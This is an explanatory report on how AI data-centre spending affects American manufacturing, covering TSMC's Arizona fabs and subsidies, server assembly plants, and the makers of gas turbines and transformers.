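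The 10% figure for computers could be too low or too high. The price of an imported server may include chip design by an American company, which raises the true domestic share, though that money goes to engineers and shareholders, not to factories. But a server assembled in America counts as a domestic product even when nearly all its parts are foreign, which makes the true share lower.

On the example's assumptions, if companies spent $500 billion in a year on data centres in the United States, about $80 billion would pay for the domestic part of the equipment. Manufacturing contributes roughly a tenth of American GDP, or about $3 trillion a year, so this would be a little under 3% of manufacturing's contribution. Including steel, cement and other building materials would raise the figure, while excluding the fees of designers and distributors would lower it. This is a lot for a single source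 of demand, and it could transform the companies that make chillers or switchgear, but it is far from enough to restore manufacturing's former place in the economy.

Hyperscalers plan to spend more than $500 billion in 2026, but much of that money goes abroad or buys other things. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. Soto and colleagues calculate that servers and networking equipment made up about a third of Amazon's physical assets at the end of 2025.

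### Orders at American manufacturers in 2026

Surveys of manufacturers suggest that some of the money is reaching American factories. The regional Federal Reserve banks ask firms every month whether their business has grown or shrunk. The answers show how widespread an expansion is, but not the dollar value of the orders behind it.

Marketplace's *Data center construction keeps driving U.S. manufacturing* (2026) covers three of these surveys from November. Sonya Ravindranath Waddell of the Richmond Fed, whose district stretches from Maryland to South Carolina, reported "solid improvement in the last couple of months", though not "gangbusters activity". Manufacturers there told the bank that demand linked to data-centre construction and other sectors had increased. Luis Torres of the Dallas Fed said manufacturing was driving growth in Texas while services remained sluggish, and that machinery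 and metals were in particular demand. The Philadelphia Fed also found rising activity and employment in its district, where factories make products including plastics, aircraft parts and medicines.

None of the three banks separated AI orders from the rest, and some Texas machine shops would probably have been busy without any new data centres. Torres said the Texas firms' customers included oil and gas producers as well as data centres, and fighting with Iran had raised energy prices, which tends to encourage drilling. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) also shows military spending growing at an annual rate of 11.7% in the third quarter, although most of the increase went on supplies for service members.

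The companies' spending plans are not adjusted for price changes, so higher prices can look like higher production too. Baker reports that the prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades before the AI boom. If a company spends 30% more on servers that have become 13% more expensive, it gets only 15% more equipment. The volume of equipment is still growing fast. According to the first official estimate, reported by Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, business investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% that quarter, after adjusting for price changes.

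Higher component prices also send more of the money abroad. Soto and colleagues identify memory as a growing constraint on AI, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's supply of the main type. When memory prices rise, a hyperscaler's capital spending rises too, and most of the extra money goes to South Korea, even if no factory has produced more. To track production at American plants, the economists recommend the Federal Reserve's index of semiconductor and component production, which measures output rather than sales.

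Growth in production capacity is less likely than growth in sales to reflect higher prices. Carrier, an American maker of heating and cooling systems, has tripled its capacity to manufacture data-centre equipment in three years. Gaurang Pandya, who runs its climate business in the Americas, told ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, that Carrier's data-centre business had doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. Higher prices may account for part of that fourfold rise. Pandya did not say how much of the added capacity was in the United States.

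Companies better known for other products are also entering the data-centre market. In *Manufacturers Can Barely Keep Up With the Data Center Gold Rush*, De Lombaerde (2026) reports that leaders of Carrier, 3M and the car-parts maker BorgWarner told a conference in June that their data-centre business was growing rapidly and that they would probably need to invest more than planned. In *Data center construction boom driving historic manufacturing opportunities*, Kapadia (2026) found newcomers ranging from the European multinationals ABB and Siemens to small family firms. Some are entering the market by buying other companies, which adds no factories to the country's total.

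Munters, a Swedish maker of climate-control equipment, is a clearer case of production moving to the United States. Its American customers have been buying chillers that it makes in Italy. In March 2025 the company announced that it would expand its plant in Daleville, Virginia, to make chillers there for the American market (Munters, 2025). The expansion adds about 200,000 square feet and brings the site to roughly 560,000, according to Cooling Post's *Munters breaks ground on US chiller facility*. Munters expected the new capacity and a chamber for testing chillers to be operating during 2026.

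Each chiller that Munters makes in Virginia instead of Italy raises the domestic share of spending on cooling equipment, though part of its price still goes abroad if the compressors or controls are imported. The effect on a whole data centre is small. In the worked example, making all the cooling equipment in the United States instead of half of it would raise domestic value added from 27% of the total cost to 30%.

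## Whether chip and server plants can take root

Foreign manufacturers have shown they can make advanced chips and AI servers in the United States. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC produces processors in Phoenix, Arizona, about as reliably as it does at home, and assembly plants in Texas mount such processors on server boards. But much of the work between these two steps still happens in Asia. The American plants cost far more to build than Asian ones, and the federal government has helped to pay for them.

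### The steps in making an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the enormous number of simple calculations that AI requires. Engineers at a company such as NVIDIA or AMD first design its circuits, which contain billions of tiny switches called transistors.

TSMC then makes the chips in a factory called a fab. Machines coat a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and add another layer. They repeat this cycle many times over months. A finished wafer holds dozens of large processors, which a saw cuts apart into pieces called dies. Chip makers name each generation of the process after a number of nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process, but the number no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip.

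The processor also needs memory that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically. In the next step, advanced packaging, a plant places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. The dies can't be used in a server until this is done. Other factories then build the packaged accelerators into servers.

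NVIDIA reports that TSMC now makes wafers for its Blackwell accelerators in volume in Arizona. But high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging still depend heavily on Asia, according to *晶圓在美、封裝在台！「美國製造」AI 晶片的骨感現實，關鍵環節仍斷鏈* (TechNews, 2026), an analysis from Taiwan. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that crucial steps in packaging Blackwell chips remained offshore in July. A Blackwell die made in Phoenix may therefore go to Taiwan for packaging and then back across the Pacific to a server plant in Texas.

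Companies are trying to close the packaging gap. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and aims to offer its main packaging methods there before 2029 (t.media). Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a campus nearby. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026), and NVIDIA agreed in July to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). Amkor then enlarged its plan to about $12 billion because customers had committed to more than the first phase could handle. It will not finish the second phase until the end of 2029, according to Evertiq's *Amkor expands Arizona campus to $12 billion investment* (2026). TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it is turning sugarcane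 fields around the small city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, 2026).

### TSMC's Arizona site

TSMC announced a $12 billion project in Arizona in May 2020. The total rose to $40 billion by December 2022, more than $65 billion by April 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion and four facilities, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

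The size of TSMC's investment in Arizona is in dispute. When the company broke ground on its fifth fab there on December 4, its chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC later explained that Wei meant the $100 billion from July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by the $365 billion figure.

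These totals are plans, and most of the money has not been spent. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) puts TSMC's worldwide capital spending for 2026 at $60–64 billion, so the Arizona plan equals more than four years of the company's total capital spending at that rate. Only one Arizona fab is producing chips in volume. The dates in the table come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

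| Plant | Process | Progress in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete; equipment due from the fourth quarter | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and newer | Under construction; equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | No process announced | Site preparation in July | No date |
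| Fifth fab | No process announced | Groundbreaking in December | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Before 2029 |

In December 2022 TSMC planned to start production at its first Arizona fab in 2024 and its second in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It met the first date, although in 2023 it had warned of a delay until 2025. The second fab will be at least a year late. TSMC had postponed it to 2028, then brought it forward because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). NVIDIA's newer Rubin AI accelerators use a 3-nanometre process, so Arizona can supply dies only for older designs until the second fab opens.

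Permits for a fab take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, which sets time limits for some approvals, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). A Taiwanese minister told reporters that TSMC had also struggled in Arizona with desert water supplies, complicated regulations, slow visas and a shortage of workers. But he said that the plant was ahead of expectations and that mass production had succeeded at the first attempt (TrendForce, *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout*, 2026).

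The best evidence of technical success is the plant's yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had spent over two years perfecting the process in Taiwan before transferring it. Arizona was also making mostly small chips, which are less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, a simple estimate of yield is:

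yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of one-square-centimetre chips would be flawless, but only 45% of eight-square-centimetre chips, which are roughly the size of a large NVIDIA die. The early comparison therefore made Arizona look better than it should have. The plant has since begun making Blackwell dies in volume, and the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* still describes its yields as comparable to Taiwan's.

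TSMC's Arizona output is large but a small part of the company's total. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, though one device can contain several. More than 90% of TSMC's capacity was in Taiwan in late 2025. Lien Hsien-ming, president of a Taiwanese economic research institute, expects the United States to have less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026). The City of Phoenix expects about 30% of the company's 2-nanometre and newer capacity to be in Arizona eventually. Both forecasts could be right, since the city's figure assumes that TSMC completes its announced projects.

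TSMC has about 3,000 employees in Arizona and plans to have 6,000 by the end of the decade, according to *TSMC's People‑First Strategy Is Reshaping Arizona's Talent Landscape* (Butler). 9to5Mac, citing the Financial Times, reported that Taiwanese workers made up about half of the workforce, although TSMC had described their presence as temporary. A lawsuit accuses the company of discriminating against Americans. More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers are nearing the end of three-year postings, and TSMC may ask some of them to stay. If Americans can replace them without a fall in yields, that would be good evidence that American workers have acquired the necessary skills.

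### What an Arizona chip costs

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in Arizona range from less than 10% to well over 100%. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July 2026 that fab construction costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). The cost per chip rises much less, because most of the money for a fab goes on machines, which cost roughly the same anywhere before tariffs.

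The research firm TechInsights has published two very different estimates of how much more it costs to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan. G. Dan Hutcheson, one of its analysts, put the difference at less than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. The firm's cost model put Arizona's cost at more than twice Taiwan's. Hutcheson explains in *The Chip Insider* that he compared two hypothetical fabs with the same capacity and equipment, built at the same time, while the model compared Arizona with an existing fab in Taiwan that had already written off much of its early spending.

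The cost gap between Taiwan and Arizona depends heavily on whether the Taiwanese fab still has to recover the cost of its buildings and machines. Suppose labour, materials and electricity cost $5,000 per wafer in Taiwan and $5,500 in Arizona, and a new fab in either place must also recover $6,000 per wafer for buildings and machines. The totals are $11,000 and $11,500, a gap of less than 5%. If the Taiwanese fab has already written off its buildings and machines, its cost falls to $5,000 and Arizona's is 2.3 times as high. The smaller gap is the better guide to where TSMC should build its next fab, though the true figure is probably higher because construction costs differ between the two places. An American newcomer competing with established Taiwanese plants faces the 2.3-fold gap.

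Customers appear willing to pay some of the difference. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost the company 5% to 20% more. Tariffs on imported chip-making machines could widen the gap. After Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, Hutcheson calculated that they would raise the price of the most advanced printing machine, of which a fab needs at least two, from $500 million to $604 million. He thought that, without exemptions, the tariffs could push Arizona's cost disadvantage close to 25%.

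TSMC can afford the extra cost. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *台積電第三季多賺68% 正評估德州建廠可能* (2026) that the margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 and that TSMC is considering another fab in Texas.

The Arizona business is also profitable now, after about $1.25 billion of operating losses in its first four years. It earned NT$36 billion, or roughly $1.1 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). Zuhair's *TSMC's U.S. Expansion Crushes the Company's Chip Margins* had reported that American production shrank TSMC's margins nearly eightfold because of labour costs and depreciation of new equipment. The later profits suggest that margins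 were low partly because the plant was new. But profit slipped in the second quarter, and new fabs will put more pressure on it as they open. Public support probably raises the reported profit too, because a grant that pays for part of a machine reduces the cost the plant must recover.

### Grants, tax credits and equity stakes

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, gave the Department of Commerce $39 billion for grants and other help with chip manufacturing. A company applies for funding for a particular project, negotiates an amount and usually receives the money in stages as it completes construction or reaches production targets. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for its first three fabs, according to TweakTown's *Taiwan is king*.

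The Act's tax credit has no fixed budget, and officials do not choose which companies receive it. It originally returned 25% of what a company spent on qualifying buildings and equipment, and a company could collect it as a payment even if it owed no tax. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% for plants that enter service from 2026, but construction must still begin by the end of 2026.

The credit can be worth far more than a grant. If all $65 billion of spending on TSMC's first three fabs qualified at the original 25% rate, TSMC would receive about $16 billion, almost two and a half times its grants. The credit and grants together would come to $23 billion, or $3.8 million for each of the 6,000 permanent jobs that TSMC promises. This is a rough estimate, because some spending won't qualify and later fabs will get the higher rate. By comparison, the region's economic development council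 expects the three fabs to bring Arizona $1.4 billion in tax revenue over 13 years, according to TSMC.

The Trump administration has also turned grants into shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of Intel, the largest American chip maker, for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was CHIPS money that Intel had won but not yet received, and the rest came from a related programme for military chips. The government has no seat on Intel's board. Taxpayers now benefit if Intel's shares rise, but the deal removed the construction and production milestones that Intel had to meet before it was paid. The government therefore gave up much of its power to insist that Intel build a particular plant.

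### Tariffs on chips

A tariff can help an American plant by making imported chips more expensive, but it also makes American data centres more expensive to build. The administration tried to avoid this in January 2026, when Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses. The tariff mainly affected chips passing through the United States on their way to other countries, so it gave hyperscalers little reason to switch to American suppliers.

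The threat of wider tariffs may matter more. Under a trade deal from the same month, a Taiwanese company building American fabs can import chips equal to 2.5 times its planned American capacity without paying the special chip tariffs. Once the fabs are complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times capacity. A company that plans to make 10,000 wafers a month in Arizona could import the equivalent of 25,000 a month during construction and 15,000 afterwards. Higher tariffs would make this exemption worth more, and so make an American fab more valuable even if it is expensive to run.

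### What the support has changed

TSMC's decisions are hard to attribute to the subsidies alone. It announced its first fab two years before the CHIPS Act became law, though it was already expecting government support. The project then grew from $12 billion to $65 billion as the Act passed and TSMC negotiated its award. TSMC later added another $200 billion without a larger grant, while Trump was threatening tariffs, Congress was increasing the tax credit and AI companies were asking for more chips. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said the company went to Arizona "at the urging of the U.S. government". That suggests policy was decisive at the start, but AI demand may have done more than policy to expand the project since.

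Subsidies don't guarantee production, as Intel's Ohio project shows. Intel announced two fabs near Columbus in January 2022 and expected to open them in 2025. It won up to $7.9 billion in grants for projects in four states, but in February 2025, short of money and customers, it postponed the first Ohio fab until 2030 or 2031. Intel has done better in Arizona, where it makes chips with its newest process, 18A. TrendForce relays reports that yields there have risen from 65% to as much as 85%, and that Intel will bring most production of one major processor back from TSMC.

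Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, had a similar problem. Samsung announced it in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024, but slowed the project because it lacked customers. The government cut its proposed grant from $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion when Samsung scaled back its plans. The plant's prospects improved in July 2025, when Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung. The order seems to have helped where a large subsidy had not, which supports OpenAI's argument that chip makers need guaranteed customers.

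Micron matters most for memory, where the American gap is widest. It won about $6.2 billion in grants for fabs in Idaho and New York. It expects its first new Idaho fab to produce memory in 2027, but it broke ground in New York only in January 2026, more than three years after announcing that project. Micron also plans to package high-bandwidth memory in the United States. Until it does, even an accelerator that TSMC makes and packages in Arizona will probably depend on imported memory.

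### Server plants and jobs

Companies can open a server plant much faster than a chip fab, because assembly doesn't require cleanrooms or lithography machines costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Wistron's 324,000-square-foot plant in Fort Worth makes modules that combine NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators with a CPU, and is preparing to make the Rubin version. Foxconn is building a larger NVIDIA server operation in Houston.

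Server plants also employ many more people for each dollar invested, as NVIDIA's figures for Wistron show.

| Project | Planned investment | Planned permanent jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first three Arizona fabs | $65 billion | 6,000 | $10.8 million |
| Amkor's Arizona packaging campus | $12 billion | 3,500 | $3.4 million |
| Wistron in Fort Worth | $0.7 billion | 1,000 | $0.7 million |

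A billion dollars therefore buys about 90 permanent jobs at TSMC's fabs and more than 1,400 at Wistron. Counting only the 500 workers Wistron had when its plant opened, its investment per job would be $1.4 million, still less than a seventh of TSMC's. Wei expects 18,000 jobs at TSMC in Arizona. If he meant the whole $265 billion plan, that is $14.7 million per job, which makes TSMC's more recent plans even less labour-intensive. He also expects 40,000 construction jobs and 20,000 indirect jobs.

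The chip plants still matter more than server assembly if the aim is value added, because Wistron's workers carry out only a late stage of production, using processors that TSMC may have made in Taiwan. Server assembly is also easier to move away again, since a company would leave behind far less specialised equipment.

The new server business at Lordstown, Ohio, could bring back about as many jobs as were lost when General Motors stopped making cars there in 2019, but it would not reverse the decades of layoffs before that. GuruFocus' *Trump's Rust Belt AI Gamble* puts planned employment at around 1,600, compared with 12,000 at GM's peak. GM had already cut the plant to fewer than 2,000 workers by the time car production ended.

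The building is 6.2 million square feet, 19 times the size of Wistron's, so Foxconn and its partners would have room to hire more people if orders grew. They also plan a demonstration data centre on the site, but it would need few workers.

### A supplier cluster or a standing subsidy

Optimists think the subsidies are worth paying for security and for an industry whose costs will fall as it grows. Patel and colleagues cite an official estimate that the 2021 chip shortage cost the United States 1% of GDP, about $240 billion, and they expect losing Taiwan's advanced chips to be far worse. If TSMC's first three fabs would prevent $240 billion of losses in such a crisis, $23 billion of public support would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a crisis during the fabs' lifetime were more than about one in ten. But the fabs would prevent much less if a blockade stopped TSMC from packaging Arizona's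 dies in Taiwan. Much of the security benefit therefore depends on American packaging plants, which cost much less than the fabs.

Optimists also expect suppliers to gather around the fabs. Taiwan's main science park in Hsinchu has at least 189 chip-related companies, and TSMC says it can get anything it needs there within an hour. Engineers can fix a fault quickly when the firm that supplied the gas or machine is next door. Arizona has attracted some suppliers, and the trade deal with Taiwan includes $250 billion to bring more of the supply chain to the United States.

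As of late 2025, though, most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had no Arizona facilities. TSMC runs its own process-gas system in Taiwan, but in Arizona it buys the gases from the industrial company Linde. An outage at Linde sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars, and the plant's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. TSMC hopes that Taiwanese chemical and equipment makers will follow it to Arizona, but Pan and Huang report that this would require changes in regulations.

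Pessimists think that American fabs will always need help. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has called the effort to subsidise them "a very expensive exercise in futility". His view draws on experience with WaferTech, a fab that TSMC founded in Washington state in 1996, naively expecting its costs to match Taiwan's. Learning by doing fixed the plant's production problems after four years, but its costs remained higher than Taiwan's and its margins on identical products stayed 20–25% lower.

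Like the Arizona plant so far, WaferTech has produced chips well but at higher cost. Its record also suggests that pessimists may be right only about new plants. TSMC would probably keep its first Arizona fab running without further subsidies, because the fab is already paid for and profitable, and its equipment would be costly to move. But advanced chip making requires a new fab every few years, and each time the company must decide again whether to pay American construction costs. If the tax credit lapses and the threat of tariffs fades, Arizona could keep its factories and still fall a generation or two behind Taiwan.

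## Whether demand for power rebuilds heavy equipment making

Power equipment is more promising than chips for American reindustrialisation, because the United States already makes a lot of it and every electricity user needs it. Orders are growing very quickly. By mid-2026 GE Vernova, the main American maker of gas turbines, had contracts equal to almost six years of output. But the company is expanding inside its existing factories, and the country still imports most of its largest transformers.

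### From the power station to the chip

A generator in a power station typically produces electricity at around 20,000 volts. A transformer raises this to hundreds of thousands of volts for the journey along the transmission lines, because high voltages waste less power. The loss in a line is:

loss = (P / V)² × R

P is the power sent, V is the voltage and R is the resistance of the line. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss to a hundredth.

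Near the data centre, another large transformer lowers the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. Switchgear divides the power among the buildings, where smaller transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. Power supplies in the racks and on the circuit boards then reduce it to about one volt for the chips. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for the seconds or minutes that diesel generators need to start.

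American factories are much stronger in some of these products than in others.

| Equipment | Where American buyers get it |
|---|---|
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova's plant in South Carolina and other American factories, plus imports |
| Large transformers | Mostly imports |
| Switchgear | Many American plants, and Mexico |
| Backup generators | Largely American factories, including Caterpillar's and Cummins's engine plants in Indiana |
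| Batteries | Mostly Asian cells, with growing American production |

### Gas turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft that drives a generator. The blades nearest the flame work in gas hotter than their melting point, so manufacturers cast them from special alloys with cooling channels inside. Few foundries can do this, and a turbine maker that wants to expand needs its suppliers of castings and forgings to expand too.

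GE Vernova, which General Electric spun off in 2024, more than doubled its turbine contracts in the year to June 2026. The figures below come from the company's published results (GE Vernova, 2025; GE Vernova, 2026) and from a July call in which it discussed its plans with investors (GE Vernova, 2026). The forecast comes from *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report on the company's third quarter.

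| End of | Gigawatts under contract |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 |
| September 2025 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 116 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | At least 130 |

Firm orders made up only 53 of the 116 gigawatts. The other 63 were slot reservations, for which a customer pays to hold a place in the production queue. By July GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A large turbine can take 18 months to install and test after it leaves the factory, so one shipped in 2031 may not supply power until 2032 or 2033. Some customers are buying smaller turbines derived from jet engines to use in the meantime, because those can be running about six months after delivery.

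Prices have risen too. GE Vernova priced its equipment orders in the first half of 2026 more than 20% above those of late 2025. ServerNews reports that the company expects its average price per kilowatt for 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025. The price of any given turbine has probably risen by less than that, because customers have been ordering more small turbines, which cost more per kilowatt, and more of the equipment that goes with large ones.

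GE Vernova is responding by raising output. It planned to go from about three gigawatts a quarter to five in the second half of 2026, or 20 gigawatts a year, and then aims for 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. The 2030 target is new. In October 2025 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no case yet for going beyond 20 gigawatts (Utility Dive, 2025), but the next nine months of orders changed his mind.

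The company can increase output without a new turbine factory. It had installed 325 new machines in its gas-turbine plants by July and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. It is also rearranging its production lines to free up space, and it has bought a small robotics firm. Castings and forgings for the 2028 increase should arrive in 2027.

The expansion has created some factory jobs. In January 2025 GE Vernova announced it would invest nearly $600 million in its American sites over two years and create more than 1,500 jobs, at turbine plants and elsewhere. By October it had added hundreds of manufacturing workers, according to Utility Dive. Ken Parks, the finance chief, said the company had begun hiring for its turbine plant in Greenville, South Carolina, about a year before the July 2026 call, so that recruits could train beside experienced workers. These jobs are better evidence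 than most promises because the company filled them before the extra output began.

Foreign manufacturers are competing for the same orders. Siemens Energy, a German company with several American plants, announced in February 2026 that it would spend $1 billion expanding its US manufacturing and create about 1,500 jobs. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbines ordered by American customers, according to a ServerNews headline. If American plants are full until 2031, buyers who need equipment sooner have a good reason to import it.

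### Large transformers and the steel inside them

American manufacturers start from a much weaker position in large transformers. In August 2025, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would meet about 80% of that year's American demand for power transformers, the large type used on the transmission grid, and about half of the demand for the smaller ones that serve streets and buildings. It expected the supply of power transformers to fall 30% short of demand. Buyers were waiting an average of 128 weeks for one, or about two and a half years, and prices had risen 77% since 2019.

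Large transformers are slow to make because manufacturers design most of them for a particular site and do much of the work by hand. Workers stack thin sheets of steel into a core and wind insulated copper around it. They dry the assembly in an oven, seal it in a tank of oil and test it at high voltage. The finished transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes. Winders take a long time to train, so a manufacturer cannot double its output just by buying more machines.

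Several companies have nevertheless announced American plants or expansions. Hitachi Energy, a Swiss-based subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi, is building what it expects to be the country's largest power-transformer factory, in South Boston, Virginia. Siemens Energy is adding transformer production in Charlotte, North Carolina. The table compares the companies' own figures and includes GE Vernova's wider American programme.

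| Project | Planned investment | Promised jobs | Investment per job | Planned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston | $457 million | 825 | $0.55 million | Opening in 2028 |
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte | $150 million | 475 | $0.32 million | Production from 2027 |
| GE Vernova, several sites | $600 million | 1,500 | $0.40 million | Spending in 2025–26 |

A billion dollars invested in power equipment therefore creates more than 2,000 permanent jobs, compared with about 90 at TSMC's first three Arizona fabs. Most of the transformer jobs don't exist yet, and some never will. In 2024 the steel company Cleveland-Cliffs announced a $150 million transformer plant in Weirton, West Virginia, where it had just closed a tinplate mill. The plant was supposed to employ 600 people, but the company abandoned the project in 2025.

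GE Vernova relies partly on imports to supply transformers. It recently took full ownership of Prolec GE, which makes transformers in Mexico and the United States. Prolec had put about $300 million into expanding its plants in both countries by October 2025, according to *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language record of an investor call. But in the first half of 2026 GE Vernova also booked $800 million of American transformer orders that its factories around the world will fill. Strazik presented this as a benefit of the takeover, because the company could not do it when it owned only part of Prolec. This helps data centres that are waiting for transformers, but it sends abroad work that a larger American industry might have done.

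Even a transformer made in Virginia may depend on foreign steel. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy of iron and silicon whose crystals point roughly the same way. The magnetic field in a transformer reverses 120 times a second on the American grid, and ordinary steel would waste far more energy as heat with each reversal. Aligning the crystals takes a long series of rolling and heating steps that few mills in the world have mastered.

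Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer of the grain-oriented electrical steel used in transformer cores, with its main mill in Butler, Pennsylvania. Newer electrical-steel projects in Arkansas and Alabama won't add to the supply, because they are for the non-oriented type used in motors. Transformer makers can import grain-oriented steel or buy finished cores from abroad, but either choice lowers the domestic share of their product and leaves the country exposed if imports stop.

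Tariffs that protect American steel mills can hurt American transformer factories. Suppose an American company uses $1 million of electrical steel in a transformer that costs $5 million to make. A 50% tariff on the steel could raise the cost of the transformer by as much as $500,000, or 10%. A foreign rival would avoid this cost unless the tariff also covered finished transformers. If it did, the American factory would no longer be at a disadvantage, but utilities and data centres would pay more.

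Solid-state transformers may eventually reduce the need for this steel inside data centres, because they change voltage with fast electronic switches and a much smaller core. GE Vernova has built a five-megawatt prototype for one hyperscaler, and ServerNews reports that another hyperscaler has ordered a six-megawatt outdoor version. These would replace small transformers on the site, but the grid would still need the giant ones.

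### Batteries and reactors

American manufacturers are further behind in batteries than in any other part of the chain. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells, and an even larger share of the cheap iron-phosphate type that suits stationary storage. American production is growing partly because demand for electric cars has disappointed. LG Energy Solution, a South Korean company, began making storage cells in Holland, Michigan, in 2025. That December, Ford announced that it would convert a car-battery plant in Kentucky to make storage batteries for data centres and the grid. About 1,600 workers there were to lose their jobs, and Ford planned to hire 2,100 for the new business, a net gain of about 500 jobs. Without the conversion, the factory might have stood empty.

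Reports of a nuclear revival often group restarts of old reactors with plans to build new ones. Microsoft and Google have supported restarts by agreeing to buy power from closed reactors, Microsoft at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Google at Duane Arnold in Iowa. A restart needs operators, repair crews, fuel and some replacement parts, but not a new reactor vessel, so it does little for heavy manufacturing.

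New reactors could do much more for heavy equipment making, especially small ones built to a standard design, because factories could make the same parts repeatedly and improve with practice. GE Vernova's first small reactor is under construction in Ontario. In the second quarter of 2026, two more projects in the United States chose the design and signed agreements for early work, but these are still far short of a series of reactor orders. An American design also does not guarantee American factory work, since the pressure vessel for the first Ontario unit is coming from a plant in that province.

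### Why the case is stronger here than for chips

The main advantage of power equipment is that its makers have customers outside AI. Whatever happens to AI, utilities need transformers to replace old ones, connect new power stations and serve growing towns. GE Vernova says data centres account for only about 20% of its turbine contracts, and traditional customers for the rest. If every data-centre contract disappeared, about 93 gigawatts of the June total would remain, or more than four and a half years of work at 20 gigawatts a year.

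That calculation is somewhat too optimistic. A utility that orders a turbine because a data centre is coming to its area counts as a traditional customer, so the true dependence on AI must be higher than 20%. Dependence is also higher in the division that makes transformers and switchgear. Data centres placed over $5 billion of that division's orders of about $14 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice what they had ordered in the whole of 2025.

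The American plants also have workers, suppliers and a record of making these machines profitably. TSMC had to bring engineers from Taiwan to start its Arizona fab, while GE Vernova's new employees could learn from colleagues already in Greenville. Some of the turbines will go abroad, since GE Vernova has about 100 customers in 26 countries. Domestic transformer makers also benefit from the weight of their product, because moving a 300-tonne machine across an ocean and then by rail is expensive and risky. Still, the country's reliance on imports shows that many buyers accept the expense and risk.

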